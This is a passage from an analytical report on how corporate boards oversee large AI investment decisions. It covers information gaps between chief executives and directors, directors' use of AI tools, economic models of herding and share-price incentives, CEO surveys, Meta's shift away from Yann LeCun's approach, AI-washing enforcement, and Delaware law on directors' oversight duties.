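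The theory is hard to test because researchers can't see what chief executives leave out, so they look for indirect signs. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied companies where most independent directors sat on at least two of the main monitoring committees. These companies were better at dismissing underperforming chief executives and limiting their pay, but they made worse acquisitions and innovated less. These results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that directors who spend more time monitoring have less time to give advice.

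Schmidt (2015) came closer to a direct test by measuring board friendliness through social ties between chief executives and directors. Investors responded better to acquisitions by companies with friendly boards when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when the chief executive needed closer monitoring.

Neither study randomly assigned directors to companies, so the results may partly reflect how companies choose directors. A company in trouble may appoint stricter directors, for example, which would make strict directors look bad for business. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, suggest reading many studies of boards as evidence about how companies select directors as well as about what those directors achieve. It is plausible that strict boards hear less, and the evidence leans that way. But this doesn't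 show how friendly an AI developer's board should be, because a board too friendly to reject any plan gains little from hearing everything about it.

### Courses, briefings, engineers and advisers

If the problem is that the chief executive controls what directors know, one answer is for directors to find other sources.

Courses are the easiest source of technical information to arrange. The business school INSEAD has offered one called "AI for Boards", which INSEAD Knowledge advertised to directors. Sikora describes education programmes as an alternative to recruiting new directors when board seats are limited. A good course can explain how companies train models and what a test result can and can't show. Management doesn't filter what an outside course teaches, but the course doesn't cover the company's own plans. A director might learn to ask about the largest scale tested, but would still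 need someone at the company to answer.

Unlike courses, briefings by the technology chief cover the company's own systems, with information that can be only days old. But management has complete control over what they include. The technology chief usually reports to the chief executive and may have championed the plan under discussion. Briefings are most useful when they start early. One company secretary told Pantelides that a board should start discussing a big decision in March if it has to give final approval in December. Directors then have time to notice what they don't understand and ask again.

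Directors who talk to engineers directly avoid several layers of summary. In the hypothetical case, a director would have learned about the shrinking savings and the mid-sized test from ten minutes with the dissenting researcher. Management can still filter what directors hear by choosing which engineers attend or by sitting in on the conversation. A board can reduce this filtering by choosing the engineers itself and meeting them without their managers. A dissenter can also be wrong, and the other five researchers in the hypothetical case were more optimistic. Adams and Ferreira's trade-off may apply to engineers too, who may stop writing down their doubts if they expect directors to step in whenever a memo mentions one.

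Outside advisers can offer a second opinion and compare the company with others. Delaware law gives directors some protection when they rely on suitable advisers in good faith. Management can filter the advice more when it hires the adviser or supplies the data. A consultant hired by the chief executive and working from the head of research's two-page summary would add little. One who reported to the board and could read the original memo would be much more useful. Still, few outsiders know enough about an AI developer's unreleased models to challenge its researchers. Internal auditors and outside evaluators go further by checking some results themselves.

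### How directors use AI

Directors can now also put their questions to an AI system. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 35% of directors in a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC said their boards used AI in their oversight work. They used it to follow trends, compare their company with others, evaluate its performance, prepare for meetings and test its strategy. Companies seem more cautious about using AI to produce board papers. Only 10% of organisations in Governance Intelligence's report used it to prepare or distribute board materials or to document meetings, though another 46% were exploring or testing it. Pantelides found that people often use AI for board papers without telling anyone, so actual use is probably higher.

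Some boards use AI systems in their own decision-making. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that in April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. At another company, a director asks an AI system to argue against every proposed acquisition. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board in 2025. The country's financial regulator says this breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

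In the hypothetical case, an AI tool could have helped a director who had only the eight-page committee paper. A good model would probably have generated questions about how large the experiments were and whether a smaller test was possible, since these are obvious to anyone who knows the field. It could also have explained why the answers mattered, but it could not have revealed that a researcher had already proposed such a test.

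### The Wharton and INSEAD experiment

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment led by Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents discussed the same business case. According to Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, the boards had the same agendas and a two-hour meeting, and the researchers kept transcripts. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on the quality and practicality of their decisions, how well members learned together, participation, use of facts, fairness, depth of discussion and the chair's performance.

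The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Assessors found that the human boards hesitated between options, made little use of the documents and rarely turned a strategy into concrete targets. The AI board cited figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and made clear decisions with next steps. It did worse at informal and interpersonal work, such as building trust.

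The study used only one AI board and one business case, so it is unclear how much the result would change with another case or a second run. AI assessors may also favour the way AI systems write, although the human experts largely agreed with their assessments. More importantly, the criteria measured how well the boards discussed the case and framed their decisions, not whether those decisions would have turned out well.

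The experiment shows that AI is good at reading everything and using it, a part of the job that part-time directors often skip. But a business case comes as a prepared set of documents, and directors often don't get the documents they need. The BCG Henderson Institute similarly says of laboratory studies of AI in business that real executives often have insufficient or inaccurate data. If the researchers had removed a crucial page from the case, the AI board might have noticed, but it would have had no way to recover the page.

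### Does AI narrow the information gap?

*How AI Could Reshape the Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI can reduce the gap between what managers and directors know. AI can certainly help directors understand board papers, and it can find public information that contradicts them, such as a competitor's failure with a similar method. But most of the facts about an AI developer's next model exist only inside the company.

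Chief executives have AI too, which could widen the gap between what they know and what their boards know, according to Ferreira and Li's model. In the model, a chief executive who can't solve a problem may ask the board for help, but asking reveals a weakness, and the board may then replace them. Private help from AI gives the chief executive less reason to ask. Shareholders can respond by choosing a friendlier board, which makes asking safer but also keeps some weak chief executives in their jobs.

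The size of the effect depends on how good the AI is. Let *a* be the chance that the board's help solves the problem, *k* the chance that AI solves it, *c* the cost to the chief executive of looking for projects, and *B* the value they place on keeping the job. Over the range where the trade-off matters, the best chance of having a board willing to dismiss the chief executive is 2*ca*/*B* without AI and 2*c*(*a* − *k*)/(*B*(1 + *k*)) with it. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 0.6, *k* = 0.2, *c* = 0.02 and *B* = 0.048), that chance falls from 50% to 28%. Giving the board AI as well offsets part of the fall, but would reverse it only if AI improved directors' abilities much more than the chief executive's.

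This theoretical result assumes a board that knows enough to solve any problem the chief executive brings to it. Few boards know that much about AI. The head of an AI developer can consult hundreds of researchers and probably wasn't asking directors for help with training methods, so there is less board advice for AI to replace. The model fits better at companies that use AI but don't develop it, where the board's business advice is more useful to the chief executive.

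AI may also affect how managers write. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people who could see an AI system's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They gave more answers, got them right less often and felt more confident. If managers react the same way when they write board papers, a figure like the research team's 55% would be even less likely to reach the board.

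Directors would gain much more from an AI tool that could search the company's internal memos and experiment results. A director could then ask whether anyone on the research team had objected to a plan and find any objections in seconds. But management would have to grant access and could limit it. Larcker and colleagues warn that giving directors more information can blur the line between overseeing a company and running it. Researchers who knew that the board could search their memos might also raise their objections only in conversations that leave no record.

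## Why executives choose popular bets over expert advice

A chief executive can receive excellent technical advice intact and still have good personal reasons to ignore it. Economists have modelled two such reasons, and neither model requires anyone to be foolish or to lie. An executive who fails by doing what everyone else did keeps more of their reputation than one who fails by doing something different. And an executive whose pay depends on the current share price gains by choosing what investors already believe in.

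### Failing with the crowd

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) attributes herding to managers' concern for their reputations. In its model, managers choose investments one after another, and employers judge each manager's ability by the choice and its result. Able managers have useful information about which investment will work, while the others have only noise, and nobody knows in advance who is able. Able managers see much the same evidence, so they usually agree, even when the evidence misleads them all.

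Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that projects A and B are equally likely to be the better one. The able managers all get the same information, which is right 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. One manager, the leader, has publicly chosen A, and a second manager, the follower, must now choose. If outsiders assume that both managers act on their own information, they will put these chances on the follower being able:

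| Follower's choice | If the project works | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the leader's | 53% | 13% |

If the follower fails alongside the leader, the estimated chance that the follower is able falls only four points from the starting 50%, because the same evidence could have misled two able managers. If the follower fails alone, it falls 37 points. Even succeeding alone leaves the estimate lower than succeeding together does, because able managers never disagree in this example and any disagreement counts against both.

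If the follower's own information favours B, it cancels out the leader's choice of A, and each project has a 50% chance of being the right one. Copying the leader then gives the follower an average rating of about 55%, compared with 33% for going alone. If outsiders realise that the follower will always copy, they learn nothing from the copying and leave the rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%. The follower would copy even with extra evidence, unknown to outsiders, that B had an 80% chance of being right, because going alone would bring an average rating of only 45%. The company would then end up with a project that had a 20% chance of being the right one.

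In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model will generally copy each other even if able managers don't share the same information. That makes the result more relevant to AI, where companies run separate and secret experiments. A chief executive whose company bought too many chips in 2026 could point out that nearly every large technology company had done the same. A chief executive who wrongly refused to buy them couldn't use that excuse.

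Outsiders can't easily tell whether executives are protecting their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews several other reasons people act alike, including learning from each other's choices. A company that copied a competitor's training method because the competitor's model was better would be using evidence sensibly.

### Choosing what investors already believe in

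*When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) shows that an executive may ignore expert advice even with no competitor to copy. This can happen whenever the executive cares about the current share price and investors have an opinion about what the company should do.

Suppose investors think there is a 70% chance that project A is better than project B. The company's experts study both and recommend one, and they are right 80% of the time. A company that always follows its experts therefore succeeds 80% of the time.

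Investors can't see the recommendation, but they can see which project the company chooses. If they expect it to follow the experts, they can work backwards from the choice:

- The experts recommend A in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A is the better project in 0.56/0.62 of those, so investors value a choice of A at 0.90.
- The experts recommend B in the other 38%. B is the better project in 0.24/0.38 of those, so investors value a choice of B at 0.63.

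Investors trust the experts but already favoured A, so they would be 90% confident in A if the experts recommended it, but only 63% confident in B if the experts recommended B. A chief executive whose pay depends on the share price will therefore choose A whatever the experts recommend.

Investors can work this out too, and then they learn nothing from a choice of A and value it at 0.70. The chief executive still can't gain by switching to B, which investors would value at 0.63 at most. The company always chooses A and succeeds 70% of the time. When the experts recommend B, it chooses a project with a 37% chance of success over one with a 63% chance. Nobody is fooled and the share price is correct on average, but shareholders lose a tenth of the value of a successful project.

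More accurate experts would reduce the problem but not remove it. If they were right 95% of the time, the chief executive would still ignore about a quarter of their recommendations to choose B, and the company would succeed 89% of the time.

Brandenburger and Polak found that investors' "prejudices" can prevail even when any number of companies face a similar decision, each with its own private information. If 20 companies each followed their own independent experts, a majority would choose the better project more than 99% of the time, so anyone could identify it by counting their choices. If all 20 instead try to raise their share prices, they all choose A, and the count gives no information about which project is better. A director who is reassured that every competitor is making the same bet may therefore be relying on the investors' original guess.

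Later work reached similar conclusions. Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski (2016) found that managers who rely too much on market prices can raise the share price through inefficient investments that reduce future dividends. In *Growth versus Margins*, Aghion and Stein (2008) studied a company that can pursue either faster sales growth or higher profit per sale. If investors watch growth, a manager who cares about the share price pursues growth, which gives investors good reason to keep watching it. This loop can make companies' sales and output swing sharply without any outside change.

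### What a board could reward

Paying executives in shares causes this problem when too much of their pay depends on the share price just after a decision. In the example, the chief executive would follow the experts if less than about half of their pay depended on that price and the rest depended on how the project turned out. Chief executives of large American companies get most of their pay in shares and options, which usually vest over several years. Long vesting periods help, but only if the result is known before the shares vest. A company may learn within a year or two whether a training method works. It can take much longer to learn whether a ten-year data centre contract was wise, and by then the chief executive may have sold the shares and left.

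If the board can see the experts' recommendation, it can act more directly by rewarding the chief executive for following it. Suppose a successful project is worth $10 billion, and the chief executive's pay rises by $1 million for every $1 billion added to the company's value. Choosing A when the experts recommend B then earns the chief executive about $2.7 million. A $3 million bonus for following the experts would outweigh that and raise the company's expected value by $1 billion.

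The bonus works only if the board can understand what the experts recommended. If directors interpret the recommendation correctly 75% of the time, the bonus has to be about $5.4 million, and at 55% it has to be $27 million. At 50%, when directors are only guessing, no bonus is large enough, because the chief executive is as likely to earn it by ignoring the experts as by following them.

Directors must also judge how good the experts are. If the experts in the example were right only 65% of the time, the company would do better to choose A even when they recommended B. The board would have to estimate a research team's accuracy from its past forecasts. A bonus for agreeing with the experts also gives the chief executive a reason to influence their recommendations, so the board would need to hear from the experts before the chief executive does, or at least separately.

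Judging the chief executive by results is easier but much less informative. Bets succeed 70% of the time when the chief executive ignores the experts and 80% of the time when the chief executive follows them, so one success gives the board almost no evidence of whether the chief executive followed their advice. Most chief executives make only a few bets of this size.

The board would also have to tolerate occasional drops in the share price. A company known to follow its experts would be worth 0.80 before it chose, but its value would fall to 0.63 whenever it announced B.

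### What chief executives say they fear

In IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), 64% of the 2,000 chief executives surveyed said the risk of falling behind on AI led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only 37% thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so some of them seem to be acting against their own judgment.

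In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared that their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. This figure isn't really comparable with the 53% from a year earlier, although UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They're Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds* presents the difference as a jump. The earlier question, as described in Help Net Security's *CEOs must act now to embrace AI or risk falling behind*, was about losing competitive advantage by investing too little in technology.

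Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Of the 900 chief executives surveyed, 65% worried more about investing too much in AI and 35% about investing too little. The questions differed, since Dataiku's was about committing to the wrong supplier before a winner emerges. Each sponsor also sells products that address the worry its survey found. Cisco sells the equipment that companies buy when they fear investing too little, and Dataiku sells software for managing AI from several suppliers, which appeals to companies that fear choosing the wrong one.

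Surveys also show that many chief executives think their jobs are at stake, as the reputation model requires. Half of the 640 chief executives in BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) said their job stability depended on getting AI right in 2026. In Dataiku's survey, 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed. The surveys don't show whether this fear makes chief executives more or less likely to follow the crowd. Doing so would offer little protection if boards would dismiss a chief executive whose AI plans failed even when everyone else's had failed too.

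When BCG asked chief executives how they felt about investing in AI, 26% in Britain, 23% in the United States and 3% in India said they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind. Far more said they were confident that AI would pay off, from 44% in Britain to 76% in India. People are probably reluctant to tell a consultancy that they are spending money because of peer pressure, so the true share who feel pressured may be higher, but most chief executives seem to believe in the investment.

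The most direct test of either model would be to find out what chief executives did when their company's own experts advised against an investment. None of these surveys collected that information. They show only that fear of falling behind is common. This fear can be entirely reasonable when competitors are improving quickly.

### Is underinvesting the greater risk?

The heads of two of the companies that spend most on AI have said that they consider underinvesting the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting (quoted in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*). In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark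 Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

This argument can be sound. If overspending would waste $200 billion and falling behind would cost $1 trillion, spending is the better choice whenever the chance that the investment is needed is above one in six (0.2/1.2). If falling behind would cost only $200 billion, the chance has to be above one in two. The conclusion depends on how much falling behind would cost and how fast the technology will improve, so a board has to be able to assess both estimates to judge the argument.

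In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why he was cautious about spending on computing capacity. He thought that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" could exist within one or two years, but that the revenue might take several more to arrive. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that he believed buying capacity for growth that came a year late would be ruinous. He accused unnamed competitors of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

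Pichai and Zuckerberg ran companies that could afford much larger mistakes, so the disagreement doesn't show that they were following a crowd. Alphabet can use spare servers for search and video, and its advertising business can pay for them. A young company that borrows against future sales has neither advantage. Anthropic also didn't clearly stay cautious. By the autumn, its compute commitments came to about twelve years of revenue, on Mowshowitz's figures.

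Sam Altman of OpenAI offered a third view in September 2026. He was worried about "the world's compute buildout plans" but not OpenAI's own, according to Kiplinger's collection. If most executives think this way, each can sincerely believe in their own project while the industry builds too much.

### Investors have changed their minds

Brandenburger and Polak's model predicts that executives will choose what investors favour. Early in 2026, investors were willing to reward spending on AI if a company explained the benefits convincingly. Meta's shares soared after it announced higher spending with such an explanation, according to Axios' *Alphabet keeps the AI spending frenzy going* (2026). In April, Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year again, to between $125 billion and $145 billion (Fortune, 2026).

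Investors also became uneasy in September after industry leaders called for slower development, according to Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). A chief executive with safety concerns would have had a financial reason to keep quiet about them.

But by then investors had started to turn against the spending itself. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6% the day after it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion in July (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026). In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the biggest AI spenders to announce a cut within six months (HedgeCo, *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*,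 2026), and a record 38% thought companies were overinvesting (Eastmoney, *美银基金经理调查*, 2026).

Alphabet's response doesn't fit the share-price model. In October, three months after its shares fell, its president, Ruth Porat, said spending would "increase significantly" in 2027. An executive who only wanted to please investors would have announced a cut. Porat may be right about demand, or may care more about competitors than about the share price. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of the votes through special shares, which protects its executives from impatient investors.

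The model may fit better at companies whose executives have less protection. The change in investors' mood will make the model easier to test. If companies cut their AI spending over the coming months while their engineers' advice stays the same, that would be good evidence that share prices had driven the spending. But nervous lenders could also explain the cuts, since the fund managers named the bonds of big AI spenders as the most likely source of a credit crisis.

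### False claims about AI

A company can also please investors by falsely claiming to use AI or by exaggerating what its AI does. This practice, often called "AI washing", is much cheaper than building a data centre.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced its first cases over false claims about AI use in March 2024. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people were stepping in on the great majority of orders.

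In a more serious case, federal prosecutors in April 2025 charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $40 million from investors by describing the app as powered by AI. According to the charges, contract workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

These cases support one premise of the share-price model, that people running companies expect investors to pay more for AI. They are weaker evidence about large technical bets, because the companies were small and the cases involved deception, which the model doesn't require. Directors can also be responsible for such deception. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives authorising AI washing as an example of a decision that courts may second-guess.

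Enforcing rules against false claims also does not stop chief executives from funding AI projects to please investors against their engineers' advice, which is the more expensive problem. A company that says it will spend $10 billion on such a project, and then does, has not broken those rules.

### Meta and Yann LeCun

Meta's turn to large language models can look like a chief executive overruling an expert. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the company's AI research laboratory in 2013 and became the company's chief AI scientist. For years he argued publicly that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, would not lead to human-level intelligence.

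LeCun argued that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text in training. He wanted to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions and can use those predictions to plan. Researchers who favoured language models could point to years of results in which more data and computing power had improved the models, often by predictable amounts.

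Meta funded both approaches for a time, and the laboratory LeCun founded built the company's first Llama language model in 2023. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed, and Zuckerberg later admitted that it had gone off course, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group for "superintelligence". LeCun now reported to Wang. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October, some in LeCun's old laboratory, and in November LeCun announced plans to leave and start a company to build world models.

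Neither economic model explains this well. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so no board or shareholder can dismiss him for being wrong, and he has less need than most chief executives to protect himself by doing what others do. He also holds a large stake in the company and has kept spending through sharp falls in its share price. He may have followed competitors because their products were better than Meta's, and any director would accept that as a reason to change course.

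Experts disagreed about language models, so Zuckerberg was not choosing between expert advice and popular opinion. Meta employed hundreds of researchers building language models, and equally distinguished scientists at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were betting on them. LeCun was the most famous expert at Meta, but fame is a poor guide to who is right about an open research question. Experts on both sides also had a career interest in the answer.

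Suppose the company in the earlier example has two independent experts instead of one, and each is right 80% of the time. They will disagree in 32% of cases. When they do, their recommendations cancel out, and project A still has its original 70% chance. A chief executive who cared only about success would then choose A. More generally, when equally good experts disagree, the popular bet is the right choice, at least if investors' opinion was informative to begin with.

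LeCun doubted that language models would reach human-level intelligence, but he agreed that they were useful and pointed out that much of the industry's computing capacity would go towards serving users. Meta could therefore accept his view of the models' limits and still build the data centres. His argument bore most directly on how much to keep spending on alternatives. Research on world models costs very little next to $125 billion a year, so a board that couldn't tell who was right could reasonably have asked Meta to keep funding both approaches.

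### When the popular bet is right

The bet on larger language models has succeeded in making them more capable. Through 2026, the models kept improving at mathematics, programming and long tasks done without supervision, and they solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The gains came partly from size, and also from training models by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check, and from giving them tools to use. A board that had blocked its company from investing in language models in 2023, on the advice of a brilliant sceptic, would have made an expensive mistake, though LeCun may yet be right that some abilities need a different design.

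This is compatible with both models. The popular project in the share-price example succeeds 70% of the time, whatever the executive's reasons for choosing it. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that executives weighed the technical evidence properly. But it does suggest that outsiders should be slow to call a popular bet herd behavior, because investors and competitors sometimes know something that a company's own experts have missed.

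Whether the bet will pay off financially is a separate question. In February, Amodei was fairly confident about the technology but much less confident about when the money would come. Zuckerberg made a similar point about railways and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, in comments quoted by Kiplinger. Both proved enormously valuable, but many of the companies that built them took on too much debt and went out of business when demand came late.

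Alphabet's results for the second quarter of 2026 support both optimists and sceptics. Lake reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion and that its operating profit more than tripled. But Alphabet's capital spending reached $44.9 billion in the same quarter, and its free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public more than 20 years ago. Chris Wood of Jefferies, an investment bank, expects the boom to end in "massive capital destruction" in the United States as cheaper Chinese models take customers. Porat replied that it was illogical to expect poor returns while demand exceeded supply. Demand exceeds supply today, but Wood is warning about prices in a few years, when the data centres now under construction will be open.

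Companies that use AI but don't build it have had mixed returns. The chief executives in IBM's survey said 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. In a 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC, covered in BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026), 33% of chief executives reported lower costs or higher revenue from AI, and 56% reported no significant benefit. Both surveys predate the best current models.

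A board can therefore approve a bet that works technically and still loses money. Most directors are better prepared to question the financial forecast than the technical one, but they may not be questioning it yet. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) quotes John Rodi of the accounting firm KPMG, who said in January that boards were "not yet fully engaged" in discussing the return on AI investments.

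## What the law asks of directors

Directors who approve a disastrous bet on AI in good faith will almost never have to pay for the losses themselves, at least in Delaware. They are more likely to be held personally liable if they knowingly let the company break the law, or if they never tried to find out about its most serious risks. Most of an AI developer's largest decisions carry little risk of personal liability for directors, although laws passed since 2025 are increasing that risk for some safety decisions.

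### The business judgment rule

Directors owe a company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors have done both. Shareholders can overcome the presumption only with specific facts about how the board reached its decision, and a large loss alone is not enough.

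Shareholders of Trans Union, a railway car leasing company, won their case against its directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had not read the agreement or asked for a study of what the company was worth. Several were experienced chief executives, and the price was far above the shares' market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves.

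A year later, Delaware's legislature let companies add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now have one. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's guide for boards, explains that the clause can't cover disloyalty or bad faith. So shareholders who want damages from directors usually have to prove one or the other.

Shareholders normally sue directors through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Since a board usually decides whether its company sues anyone, the shareholders must first show that this board couldn't decide fairly, for example because most directors would probably be liable themselves. Many suits fail at this stage, even though the court assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. If a suit survives, the shareholders still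 have to prove those allegations.

### The oversight cases

The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 1995 and paid about $250 million over claims that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps it informed about legal compliance. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), he called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win. Boards overseeing AI therefore can't simply wait to hear about problems, though a modest reporting system may satisfy a court.

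Delaware's highest court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions connected to a fraud. The directors hadn't known about the failures, and the bank had a compliance department that reported regularly to the board. The court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit against the directors. It held that directors breach their duty only if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, they are liable only if they know they are not doing their job. If a developer's testers overlook a model's ability to break into computer networks, and so never warn the board, *Stone* probably protects the directors.

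In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors had no comparable system. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) describes how listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people in 2015, forced a total recall and nearly bankrupted the company. Blue Bell's managers followed some food safety rules and sometimes told the board about operations, but nothing required them to tell it about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It held that a board must make its own effort to stay informed about "mission critical" compliance, as JD Supra explains, and can't let managers decide what the board is told.

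Model safety would be a strong candidate for a mission-critical subject at Anthropic and OpenAI, which make little besides AI models, just as Blue Bell made little besides ice cream. A developer's board that heard about safety tests only when the chief executive chose to mention them would closely resemble Blue Bell's.

The Blue Bell case went to trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, but reported that their testimony about how the company monitored warnings had surprised the court. The court does not appear to have published a decision yet. An oversight trial against Meta's directors over users' privacy began in July 2025, but the two sides settled on its second day for an amount later reported to be $190 million (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million*,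 2025).

The 2021 *Boeing* decision is the closest of these cases to AI because it involved software. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control program pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed claims that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it ignored the warning from the first crash. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the suit, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

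The second half of that ruling matters most for a company that releases models. Tests can miss a danger, so the first clear evidence of one may be an incident. If a board responded to a serious incident by discussing only press coverage and sales, it would repeat the mistake that shareholders accused Boeing's directors of making.

In *SolarWinds* (2022), by contrast, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the shareholders' suit against the directors. Hackers whom the American government linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A board committee had heard one briefing on cybersecurity, and the full board had not discussed the subject at any meeting in the two years before the attack. Glasscock thought this was poor oversight but did not find bad faith. The company had some form of reporting system, the harm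 came from outside criminals, and the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds itself broke the law. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. Directors of an AI developer could make the same argument if criminals used its model to attack a hospital.

### Broken laws and bad bets

Oversight claims that survive dismissal have generally involved a company that broke a law or regulation, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes in its discussion of SolarWinds. In September 2025, for example, the Court of Chancery mostly refused to dismiss claims that the leaders of Teligent, a drug company, had no proper system for overseeing compliance with drug regulations, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

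Courts treat losses from business risks very differently. Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars on securities tied to risky American mortgages, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored many public warnings. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims. It said that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging a business risk.

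The $40 billion data centre contract imagined earlier is a business risk. If the directors signed it knowing that two senior researchers doubted the training method, at worst they would have misjudged that risk. Cheating on the tax due on the data centres would be different, because directors may not choose to break the law even when it would be profitable.

Safety can be a matter of legal compliance or of business judgment. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed food and aviation rules, so when their boards failed to oversee safety, they also failed to oversee legal compliance. Until recently, an AI developer that released a dangerous model might have broken no rule specific to AI. In that case, a court could have treated the release as a business decision, however many people it harmed.

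A second Boeing case shows how much a reporting system protects directors. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the first suit proceed, dismissed the case. Since the crashes, Boeing had set up detailed reporting to the board on safety and manufacturing. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, reports that Zurn refused to treat the many updates as evidence that the directors had ignored warnings, and that she agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Nelles and Traps's firm represents Boeing and the directors, so they have a reason to read the ruling broadly. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, by lawyers at another firm,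 gives much the same account, saying that even gross negligence isn't enough to make directors liable without a conscious disregard of duty.

### Relying on experts

Directors are also "fully protected" under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company has selected with reasonable care. A law firm's memo discussed on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance, cites this section as one reason most boards don't need an AI expert of their own.

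The protection has limits, which the Delaware Supreme Court listed in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about Disney's severance payment to its president, Michael Ovitz. Shareholders can try to show, for example, that:

- the directors didn't actually rely on the expert;
- they had no good reason to believe that the question was within the expert's competence;
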